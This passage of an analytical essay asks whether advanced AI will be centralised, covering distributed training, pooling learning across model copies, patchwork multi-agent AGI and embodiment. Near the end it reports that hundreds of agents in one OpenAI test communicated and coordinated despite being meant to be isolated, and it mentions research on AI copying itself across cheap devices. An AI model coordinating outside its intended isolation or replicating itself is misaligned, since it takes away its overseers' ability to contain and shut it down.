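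SparseLoCo cuts the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block needs 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send everything at full precision. The participants also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps. They computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, over connections with download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of at most 110.

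Each round, a program called a validator tested a sample of the contributions to keep out bad ones. It measured whether a participant's changes made the model better at predicting text. It also checked whether the changes helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, as they should if the participant had done the work. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain.

The model compares reasonably well with older ones trained in data centres. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four choices per question, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for LLM360 K2. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6, against 84.3 and 82.9). Lidin and colleagues point out that the three models had different training data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. The comparison shows that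 the method works at this size, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the scores are little evidence of whether the method could produce a leading model.

In both of these runs, each participant needed a whole server of data centre accelerators. In the Agora project, Avraham and colleagues split the model by layers instead, so that a participant could join with a single consumer graphics card. Their run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

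The model is split into seven stages, with several machines on each. A small program sends each piece of text through one machine per stage, giving more work to faster machines and avoiding broken ones. The intermediate results passed between stages are compressed to be about 100 times smaller. To keep their weights similar, machines on the same stage average a different 5 per cent of them in the background every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

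Contributors supplied 330 machines, about 60 of them at any one time, and the run continued through 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The network processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a central H100 cluster would. Large models might suit this arrangement better than small ones. As layers get wider, the computing per layer grows with the square of the width, but the messages between layers grow only in proportion to it, so machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

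The final loss, a measure of prediction error, was close to that of a centralised comparison run. But that run used the same compressed design and stopped before halfway, so it doesn't show how much the compression itself reduces quality.

The run was also less leaderless than its description suggests, because one company, Pluralis, was in charge even though the hardware had many owners. Pluralis supplied every machine for the first and last stages and four for each of the five stages in between, for a total of 44, while contributors supplied about 60. It also decided who could join and stored the saved copies of the model. Only Pluralis had the whole model, since each contributor held a single stage and could not have run the model alone.

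Reinforcement training, in which a model practises on problems, is easier to spread across sites. To make INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect trained an existing model with 32 billion weights, using more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems. The machines could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they kept working while the latest weights were being sent. Generating attempts took about four times as much computing as updating the weights. The company used a central cluster for its next and larger run, INTELLECT-3.

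### How far behind the internet runs are

| Run | Hardware at any one time | Weights | Training text | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | About 160 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | about 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | About 100 machines, equal on paper to 40 H100s | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²² |
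| Grok 4, for comparison | One company's data centre | Not public | Not public | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than those of the leading models. Internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year since 2020, and leading runs fivefold. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years (or five, using the rounded rates given here).

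The two runs reported in 2026 fall below that trend. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI wrote, is within the range of the runs Epoch AI had counted, and Pluralis-8B is smaller than INTELLECT-1. A 20-fold increase on the largest earlier runs would have meant about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, and neither run is close to that. However, two runs are too few to prove that growth has stalled, and Pluralis deliberately limited its contributors to small accelerators.

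Epoch AI doubts the trend could last, because volunteers would have to find so much hardware. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins on people's home machines. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin miners have installed equipment worth around $30 billion, which suggests a higher limit. The same money would build a gigawatt AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than were used to train Grok 4. But Bitcoin pays its miners, so an AI project would have to offer a comparable reward.

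Demand for places in the Pluralis-8B run gives some idea of present interest. Requests to join came from just 612 internet addresses, but totalled 3.3 million because the software at those addresses kept trying again. The organisers turned away nearly all the requests, mostly because the run was full.

The leading companies' training runs are growing too. If one of these companies built the 10-gigawatt design, its run would be about 100,000 times the size of Covenant-72B's. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop much larger training runs over the internet, but that these are unlikely to catch up with the leading companies' runs this decade.

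### Running a finished model over the internet

Running a model takes far less communication than training one, so volunteers can run larger models than they can train. BigScience's page *Petals* reports that the volunteer software of that name runs Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, at up to six tokens a second, and Falcon, with 180 billion, at up to four.

A model split across distant machines generates text slowly because each token has to pass through the whole chain of machines before the next can start. If the chain has ten machines with a delay of 20 milliseconds between neighbours, the trip takes 200 milliseconds and the model can't exceed five tokens a second, however fast the machines are.

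Weak hardware slows a distributed model further. Anthropic's researchers spread a model with 26 billion weights over 15 cheap Android TV boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At that speed, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about seven hours, compared with 28 minutes at six tokens a second.

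Each answer is slow, but the network can handle many conversations at once. While one machine works on one user's token, the others can work on tokens from other users. A scattered AI could therefore do a lot of work that isn't urgent, but it would do badly at tasks that need quick reactions or a long sequence of thoughts.

A company with linked sites can avoid these delays by keeping a whole copy of the model at each site. If the model were too large for any one site, the company could divide its layers among the sites, and each token would go round the ring once. On the 4,800-kilometre ring, the signal delay would be 24 milliseconds per token, limiting the speed to about 40 tokens a second. Computation at each site would slow it further, but a single instance spread over half a continent could still run faster than Petals does.

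### Which kind of spreading is realistic

If the first advanced AI needs a leading-scale training run, one company could realistically train it across several linked sites. The network adds less than one per cent to the cost, companies already link sites over short distances, and newer methods tolerate both distance and breakdowns. A single campus is still simpler, so the choice will probably depend on how much power a company can get in one place. A pool of volunteers would need about a thousand times more computing than the largest volunteer runs have used, and that requirement is growing.

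Advanced AI may need much less computing than today's leading models. A volunteer network could then build it, but would have to do so before any company did, because a company that knew the same method, or found it independently, could apply it with a thousand times the hardware. The volunteers' best chance is probably to start with a strong model whose weights are already public and improve it through practice on problems, as INTELLECT-2 did. They would then depend on someone else having paid for the original training.

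The hardware is therefore less certain to be in a few large data centres than to be run by one company. Twenty-three sites from Illinois to Georgia are more than a few, and the number matters to anyone who might have to shut the system down. But a single operator would own or rent all of them, start and stop the run, and hold the finished weights.

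## Does sharing knowledge between copies favour one central system?

A company that trains a model across 23 sites ends up with a single model. The company can then run thousands of copies, and each copy will meet problems that the others haven't seen. The third claim in the chain is that the copies can share whatever they learn, and that this will keep an advanced AI a single system.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). He contrasts digital computers with brain-like hardware, where knowledge depends on the quirks of one particular device and is lost when that device fails. Nobody can copy the connections in one person's brain into another's. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton explained that people can only pass on what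 they have learned by producing sentences, and the listener's brain has to work out which connections to change.

Digital computers can run the same weights on different hardware. Thousands of copies of a model can each study a different dataset, calculate how it would change the weights, and average the changes, so every copy benefits from what all the others saw. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

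He is clearly right about training, because developers already split training data among machines in this way. The argument for a central system also relies on the assumption that copies will share what they learn on the job after the original training ends.

### How pooling could put one system ahead

The number of copies could be very large. Suppose an H100 can generate 2,000 tokens a second in total from a model with 70 billion weights, and each copy needs 40 tokens a second. A training cluster of 24,000 H100s could then run 1.2 million copies. (Copies with long working memories would need more of the accelerators' memory, so fewer would fit.)

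Suppose a million copies work as accountants, engineers and robot drivers. A copy working nonstop would meet a problem that comes up once in 100,000 hours about every 11 years, while the million copies together would meet it ten times an hour. If they pool their experience, the operator can give the first copy's solution to all of them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines a company built on this idea. Its workers and managers are all AIs, so it can copy its best engineer, or a team that works well together, as often as its hardware allows. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees only filtered reports on his staff's work, whereas in Patel's firm a central AI called "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn, through written summaries, the models' internal representations or direct edits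 to the weights. Patel gives only a 25 per cent chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

These pictures show why pooling beats working alone, but not that one big pool beats several smaller ones. If ten rival companies each ran 100,000 copies and shared nothing, every company would still meet the problem in the example once an hour and could soon solve it. The single pool has a real advantage only with much rarer problems. A problem that came up once in a billion hours would reach the pool of a million copies every six weeks, and each of the ten companies about every 14 months.

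More data also brings diminishing returns. A neural network's errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data. With an illustrative exponent of 0.1, ten times as much data would cut errors by about a fifth.

A small lead could still grow, because a slightly better system would win more customers, and working for them would give it more experience to learn from. In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) made a related point about computing in general, that sharing knowledge faster enlarges markets and so gives people more reason to produce it. They also warned that gathering information in one place makes it easier to gather authority there.

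However, the leader would find it hard to keep its knowledge from rivals, who can train their own models to imitate its answers. Hinton calls this kind of training slow and painful when the learner is another brain-like machine, but a digital model can train on millions of answers without a break. The leader's advantage therefore depends partly on how much of its knowledge rivals can recover from the answers it sells.

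### Do the copies need to be in one building?

Hinton often compares how much data digital copies and people can share. He said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits, in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He puts a spoken sentence at roughly 100 bits, according to Jason vs the Noise's (2026) notes on one of his talks. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, another commentary on his argument, gives a rate of 39 to 60 bits a second for human communication.

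A trillion bits allows only one bit for each of a trillion connection weights. Eight bits per weight is more usual, so an update to all of them would be 8 trillion bits. Someone speaking at 50 bits a second would need about 5,000 years to convey it.

| What the copies share | Size | Over a 60-megabit home connection | Over a 400-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-word note | About 48,000 bits | Under a millisecond | Under a microsecond |
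| A heavily compressed update to a trillion weights | About 0.22 trillion bits | 1 hour | Half a second |
| An update at eight bits per weight | 8 trillion bits | 37 hours | 20 seconds |

The compressed figure assumes that the method used to train Covenant-72B, the volunteer-trained model, would work equally well on a trillion weights. That method sent less than a quarter of a bit per weight, and the model still learned. Most of the bits in a full update therefore carry little useful information, so counting them all exaggerates how much more the copies learn than people do. The sentence "the bridge is closed" can help a driver more than a gigabyte of small adjustments.

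Patel expects copies to share internal representations with almost no misunderstanding, but in a footnote he considers whether text might work better, because fitting a lesson into a limited number of tokens forces the sender to compress it into an actual insight.

The copies don't need to be in the same building for any of these exchanges. A twenty-second delay would be far too long between the layers of a model, but it hardly matters to copies that exchange lessons once an hour. Patel's own example is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the driving records of millions of people in many countries.

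The usual comparison between AI copies and people in cities can mislead. Patel suggests that gathering talented people in cities and top firms brings large benefits because knowledge flows slightly better between them. He also quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as "collective brains" whose inventiveness depends on how freely information spreads. The argument is that if people benefit so much from a slight improvement, AIs that can share everything should benefit far more.

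This is only an analogy, and it is weak on location. People gain from living close together because much of what they know is hard to write down and easiest to pass on in person. Copies of a model can send each other their full working records from anywhere with a good connection, so they have less reason than people to gather in one place. Cities also bring together people who know different things and work for different employers, so their success supports connecting many separate minds at least as much as it supports merging them into one.

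### Do the copies need the same weights?

Today's models mostly don't learn while in use. An essay in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), criticises Hinton for giving the public the impression that they do. Developers change the weights mainly when they prepare a new version. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is usually rereading stored text with the same weights.

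The leading general-purpose models still appear to work this way in 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed continual learning among the main abilities that agents lacked, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Hinton similarly said, at an event that the software company Workday reported on, that models lack "fast weights", connections that adapt quickly and then fade, as those in a brain do.

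OhmyNews also objects, less convincingly, that one copy's experience might raise a weight that another's would lower. Such conflicts arise at every step of ordinary training, and averaging usually handles them well enough. The lack of learning on the job is a bigger gap in the argument, but it may not last. A developer can already collect records of its copies' work and train the next version on them, and could in principle do this every day.

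Commentators disagree about whether millions of copies that did learn could stay synchronised. Sceptics point out that training a network on one task often makes it worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A model's weights can hold only so much, so a full model has to lose something to learn something new. If a million copies trained separately on a million different jobs, nobody could expect averaging them to produce one model of the same size that did every job as well as the specialists.

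Their opponents answer that every large training run already combines updates from thousands of machines, some of them slightly out of date. They propose an arrangement in which the working copies never train at all:

1. Each copy does its ordinary work.
2. When it meets something new or difficult, it sends a few kilobytes of text to a central group of accelerators.
3. That group trains continually on the difficult cases from all the copies.
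4. It sends out the changes to the weights, so that no copy is more than a few hours behind.

The copies would send very little data to the centre. If a million copies each sent five kilobytes an hour, they would send about 11 megabits a second in total, which a home connection could carry. Sending updates back to the copies is harder. Supporters of this arrangement expect each update to take megabytes, but the compression used for Covenant-72B would leave about 27 gigabytes for a trillion weights. Reducing that to megabytes would mean changing far fewer numbers, for instance by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged. However, many copies in a data centre use the same stored weights, so one delivery can update all of them.

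Sceptics also argue that copies at work would benefit from specialising, whereas machines in a training run all draw on the same mixture of data. A model trained only on genetic sequences might predict them better than a model of the same size that also had to learn computer code, although people dispute this too. Once two copies have different weights, an update made for one may not suit the other.

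Both sides seem to be right, but about different arrangements. Copies that train alone for a long time diverge, and even the eight groups in a DiLoCo run may waste up to a third of their computing. Training in short rounds from a common starting point works much better. So an operator that wants to pool experience will probably use one central training run that learns from the working copies' data. The operator can still spread that run over several sites.

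Identical weights also have a drawback, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss one fault in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but may still miss one in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot.

The same thing happens when copies estimate a quantity and average their answers. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are the same. Then *n* copies are worth only this many independent ones:

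n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, a million copies together are about as accurate as ten independent estimators, and adding another million makes almost no difference. Similarly, in research, a million copies that find the same ideas promising will pursue the same ones, and a discovery that seems unlikely to one copy will probably seem unlikely to all.

An operator can reduce the problem by giving copies different instructions, different information or some randomness in their choices, but these measures may not remove a blind spot in the weights. It is more reliable to keep several models with different training and have them check each other's work and exchange findings as text. Pooling therefore favours a shared store of experience, but the best use of that store may be to train several different models.

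### Does pooling favour one decision-maker?

The classic argument against central decision-making is in the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek argued that a planning board could never have all the information it needed to run an economy, because so much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shopkeeper knows which lorry is leaving half empty and which customer will wait a week. Such facts may reach a central office too late or not at all, so Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

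In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both parts of this case. It can turn unwritten know-how into data and weights that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more information than human managers could.

Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. The question is who should own the ovens and other equipment. A manager who owns her equipment has more reason to study local tastes, because she could still earn something from that effort if she fell out with head office. If nobody else can have her knowledge, it is best that she owns the equipment too. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, head office can own both, and central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

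λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ measures how much more valuable extra effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could get without head office. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. (Central ownership can also be better below that level, but the model doesn't guarantee it.)

With *N* branches, of which head office can handle only *K* at once, the condition becomes

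λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 branches and α is still 0.2. A head office that can handle ten of them needs λ to be above 12. If AI lets it handle all 100, a λ of just over 1.2 is enough. The threshold falls this steeply partly because the model gives head office no coordination gains, or even ordinary gains from working with a manager, at the branches it can't process. But the direction seems right, because a central office that can keep track of everything has more to gain from being in charge.

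Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples from long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Both companies made more decisions centrally without moving their shops.

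These cases support the claim that better information can move decisions to the centre, but they concern ordinary companies with human managers, and they don't show that one company would absorb the rest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept several limits to centralisation. Machines may still do badly in rare situations where they have little data. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes just as long, so a rover there has to make its own decisions. A drone that must react within milliseconds does too. Privacy and competition laws can stop a company from pooling data even when pooling would be efficient.

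The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also spread from the centre to the branches. Goldfarb gives the example of a café chain, where the head office often has the scarce skills, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while the branches follow a manual. If AI makes those skills cheap to copy, a café owner might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but expect the gains from coordination to outweigh it where the branches depend heavily on each other.

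Goldfarb's best example is Shopify, which gives many small sellers the same tools for payments, logistics and analysis while each seller runs its own business. An AI company could similarly pool lessons from all its customers' copies while letting each customer choose its own goals. Copies can therefore share what they learn while many different customers decide what they do, at least from day to day.

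Hayek's point also holds in a weaker form, because much of what a copy sees on the spot is useful only there. If one shelf in a warehouse is loose, the copy in that warehouse can act on it without consulting a central system. A note about the shelf has no value to a copy in another warehouse, or to anybody once the shelf is fixed. Hayek wrote that the knowledge he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics", and the economist Daron Acemoglu, in a column that Khaleej Times carried, took this to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. That goes too far if the model has a copy on the spot, because the copy can see what the shopkeeper sees.

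The stronger case for central control is that whoever runs the training step chooses which lessons to keep, what behaviour to reward and which copies get the new weights. Customers may set the daily tasks, but the operator can change how every copy carries them out. Rivals could avoid depending on that operator by building their own pool, although they would have to give up the leader's experience or imitate it from outside. They could also agree to share a pool, but they would need a way to decide together how to train it.

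Patel thinks that AI firms will grow much larger than today's because copies can coordinate so easily, but he doesn't think a single firm will inevitably run the whole economy. He argues, drawing on the essayist Gwern Branwen, that a firm's internal plans need an outside test. Profits and losses now provide that test, but they can stop being an effective check on a firm that grows too large. He also expects the conflict of interest between shareholders and whoever runs the firm to get worse, because the AI in charge would know everything its copies had learned, while the shareholders would know no more than they do today. They would still own the weights and could order changes, but they would rely on the AI for most of what they knew about the firm.

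## Could the first advanced AI be many cooperating agents instead of one system?

Patel's imagined firm runs on copies of one model. General ability might instead come from many different AI programs that trade tasks with one another, though no single program could match skilled people at most work. The first advanced AI would then have no single set of weights and perhaps no single owner.

### Drexler's AI services

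In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls this idea comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation service may need a lot of knowledge about chemistry and history to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only for translation.

The range of services can keep growing because one of the services is building new ones. Drexler argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. The resulting tools can produce new services on demand. This does not require the self-rewriting program that earlier accounts of runaway AI often assumed.

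A request also has to reach the right service. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service with a long list of numbers, so that similar ones have similar lists. Each service then covers a range of tasks, like an area on a map. A new task goes to the nearest service. If it falls in a gap between services, a development service trains something to fill the gap, which is slow and takes a lot of resources the first time. Finding the nearest service is fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest of more than ten million such lists in milliseconds on one processor.

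Drexler expected most AI services to specialise. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because the two have little in common, and he thought machines would do best the same way. Putting both into one program would only recreate the division of labour inside that program, where it would be harder to inspect.

He left open whether the services would have many owners. He wrote that AI research could stay spread over many groups, but that private tools that improved quickly could also put one group far ahead. He also expected somebody to build a single general agent eventually unless others prevented it, since the services would make that easier, but he thought it would come later than the services and add little.

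### How a patchwork could get there first

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, which the paper calls patchwork AGI. In its example, an agent has to produce a financial report that no agent in the group could produce alone. It asks a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then writes up the results.

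A network of models could count as advanced before any single model does. For illustration, suppose there are 100 kinds of intellectual work, and an AI counts as advanced if it can do 90 of them. The best model can do 80. A weaker model can do 70, including 12 that the best model can't. A network that sends every task to the right model can do 92, so it qualifies. But if the weaker model can do nothing that the best one can't, the network stays at 80. And if one task in twenty goes to a model that can't do it, the network's total drops from 92 to about 87, too few to qualify.

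Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to form such networks for economic reasons. A leading model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and developers build specialised agents to meet the demand. Agents also differ because of their scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and a fixed sequence of steps. Scaffolding that helps with one kind of work can hinder another.

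A network can use its agents' different skills only if the agents can find one another and exchange tasks. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent help them do this. The network's growth also depends on how cheaply and easily companies can replace human labour with agents. Tomašev and colleagues point to electricity and information technology, where companies spent years reorganising before productivity rose. The network will stay sparse if agents are as awkward to adopt, but it could become dense very quickly if standards bring the cost of connecting them close to zero.

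A network of agents might become a patchwork AGI gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up tasks. Such a program may not be necessary if agents can buy skills directly from each other. People could also fill some gaps. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks.

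A developer can test a single model for general ability, but there may be no clear moment when a patchwork of agents acquires it. The main sign would be that the network routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for clusters of agents that keep communicating heavily with each other.

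The main sign is hard to apply because what an agent can do alone depends on the tools its owner gives it. An agent that can't run code will fail at the financial analysis, but its owner can add a tool for that. A network's success is therefore weak evidence if one of its members could do the same job with better tools.

### The case for one broad model

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which came out of several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo disagrees with many of Drexler's conclusions. He argues that many complex tasks don't split into parts. While writing the essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing.

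Ngo also argues that a single system would be more efficient. People use mostly the same mental faculties for every task. If many services need the same faculties, building them once in one system takes less work. A system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would also save its developers from training a new service for each one.

The services also need an overseer to combine them for unfamiliar jobs. Ngo thinks it would need to understand the world broadly and be able to carry out long plans, which would make it much like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of services too, in which case they would disagree only about whether it could compete with a unified one.

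Ngo also expects companies to remove people from decision-making. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep one, and its separate AI services may merge into one system with a goal such as raising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

The two were closer on timing than this suggests. Ngo thought it plausible that services would replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single *superhuman* system. Advanced AI is a lower standard than superhuman AI, so even Ngo's view was compatible with a collection of services reaching it first.

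Since 2019, Ngo's view has held up better on how AI systems learn, and Drexler's on how people use them. The leading companies' main products are now general models that translate, write programs, interpret images and answer medical questions, although Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. But customers use instructions, tools and sometimes extra training to give these models narrow jobs. Drexler's specialists also exist as the "experts" inside many large models, but a developer trains those experts together as parts of one model, so nobody could trade them separately on a market.

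Single models have also improved since Tomašev and colleagues wrote. They based their case partly on models' uneven abilities, and noted that most models could not reliably complete programming tasks that take a person three hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. Models may still have odd gaps in their abilities, but a network has less to add as developers close them.

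### What controlled tests of groups found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small groups on six sets of tasks, using nine models, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents in each group ran the same model, and the group had the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning steps as the single agent.

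In the uncoordinated groups, each agent worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centrally coordinated groups, a lead agent divided up the work and checked the results. The changes below are relative to the single agent, so the centrally coordinated group's 81 per cent gain in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 35 to 63 per cent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with an uncoordinated group | Change with a central coordinator |
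|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Kim and colleagues also tested groups whose members debated directly with each other. These groups did best on the web searches, beating the single agent by 9 per cent, and on the office tasks, beating it by 6 per cent. Averaged across all the tasks and kinds of group, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than the single agent.

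The results depend mostly on whether the work can be split between agents. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the company's operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of steps before covering enough.

In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In the coordinated group, one agent handled the recipe, another did the crafting, and a third checked an inventory that all of them could already see. Sending messages took effort that the single agent put into the task. Agents in a group also know only what the others tell them about their work, while a single agent can see the full record of its own.

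The Minecraft result supports Ngo's claim about tasks that don't split. The financial result is weak evidence for a patchwork, even though it resembles Tomašev and colleagues' own example of a financial report. All the agents in a group ran the same model, so the gain came from dividing the work, not from combining models with different strengths. One company could get the same gain with copies of its own model. A proper test of the patchwork hypothesis would compare the best network of models from different developers with the best single model, using the same tools and budget, over many kinds of work.

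Coordination also takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. They report that mistakes caused 17 times as much extra work in uncoordinated groups as in a single agent, and about four times as much in centrally coordinated groups. But the groups' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

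Kim and colleagues infer from these results that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The rule is rough, since a coordinator made the command-line results worse even though single agents were well below that level, and debate improved the office results even though single agents were well above it. If the rule is broadly right, groups will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, and will be most useful on tasks that are still too hard for one agent.

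These experiments are a limited guide to what large networks could do. The groups had at most four agents, and the models were far behind the best of 2026. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems per model, so the 3 per cent loss in fixing software amounts to two or three failures in 160 attempts. The most important limitation is the fixed budget. It makes the comparison fair, but a company with spare hardware could give a group many times the computing that one agent can use.

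Larger groups run into a problem familiar from human organisations. Among *n* agents there are

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs. Eight agents make 28 pairs, and 30,000 make about 450 million, so a large group can't work if everybody has to talk to everybody else. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this cost by having groups of agents build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. In larger groups, both the total and the amount per agent went up. The optimum could be very different for other work, especially for jobs that hardly need the agents to communicate.

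### Thousands of agents under one operator

Companies already run far larger numbers of agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in one OpenAI test exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 acted together.

In both cases one company supplied the agents and ran them on hardware it owned or rented, so the many agents ran on centralised hardware. If one H100 can run 50 copies of a model with 70 billion weights, as in the earlier example, thirty thousand agents would fit on 600 H100s, about a thousandth of what the New Carlisle site holds. Anthropic's models may be much larger, but even if each agent needed a hundred times as much hardware, all of them would fit into about an eighth of the site.

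Anthropic's number doesn't show how many of the agents were working together, and many may have had unrelated jobs. METR's finding is better evidence about cooperation, because hundreds of agents coordinated even though their operator had meant to keep them apart. A company's agents could therefore act as one system even if the company had set them up as separate systems.

A patchwork would have to coordinate agents from different owners, who would choose different models and give them different goals. A coordinator inside one company can assign a task, but an agent in a patchwork would have to find a supplier, judge its work and pay for it, and no owner would have a record of the whole exchange. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI groups have an advantage over human ones because the agents can be copies of one model and a coordinator can deal with each of them directly. Those advantages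 mostly belong to a company that runs its own agents. The advantage of a patchwork is that its models vary, so they would share fewer blind spots.

Agents with separate goals might still cooperate. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which AI agents divided up products between them without being told to. But dividing up a market is much easier than doing most of the intellectual work that people do.

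Even a group of agents with thousands of owners might run in a small number of data centres, because the owners would probably rent computing from the same few large companies. Decision-making would then be much less centralised than the hardware.

The first advanced AI will probably involve many agents, because splitting up work helps with some tasks and companies already do it on a large scale. The agents are more likely to be copies of one or a few general models run by a single operator than a mix of models from different developers. A mix could still come first if the leading models have persistent weaknesses that other developers' models can make up for. It might not stay ahead for long, because the leading developers would learn from its successes which abilities their own models lacked.

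## Does general intelligence need a body?

The chain of claims assumes that an AI can become generally intelligent without a body. If it can't, the first advanced AI will be a robot, or its developers will have to train it through robots, and the prediction of a bodiless system in a data centre will be wrong.

Alan Turing considered this question in 1948. Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing imagined replacing every part of a person with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels. A computer "of immense size" would control the robot from a distance, which is close to the fourth claim in the chain. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical. He proposed starting with a brain that had more or less no body and trying it on games, languages, translation, cryptography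 and mathematics.

People who say that AI needs a body may mean that it can't become intelligent without one, that it needs data from robots to learn physical work, or that it needs robots to act on what it knows. Of these three meanings, only the first would contradict the prediction. A company can collect data from robots and train the AI on it in a data centre, and the fourth claim already assumes that the AI will act through robots.

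Whether general intelligence needs a body also depends on how it is defined. If AGI must be able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, it needs a body by definition. Advanced AI, as defined at the start, has to match skilled people at intellectual work, which less obviously requires a body.

### Do words get their meaning from sensing and acting?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how a computer's symbols could get their meaning from anything except more meaningless symbols. Someone who knew no Chinese would have the same problem trying to learn it using only a dictionary written in Chinese, because every definition would lead to more unfamiliar characters.

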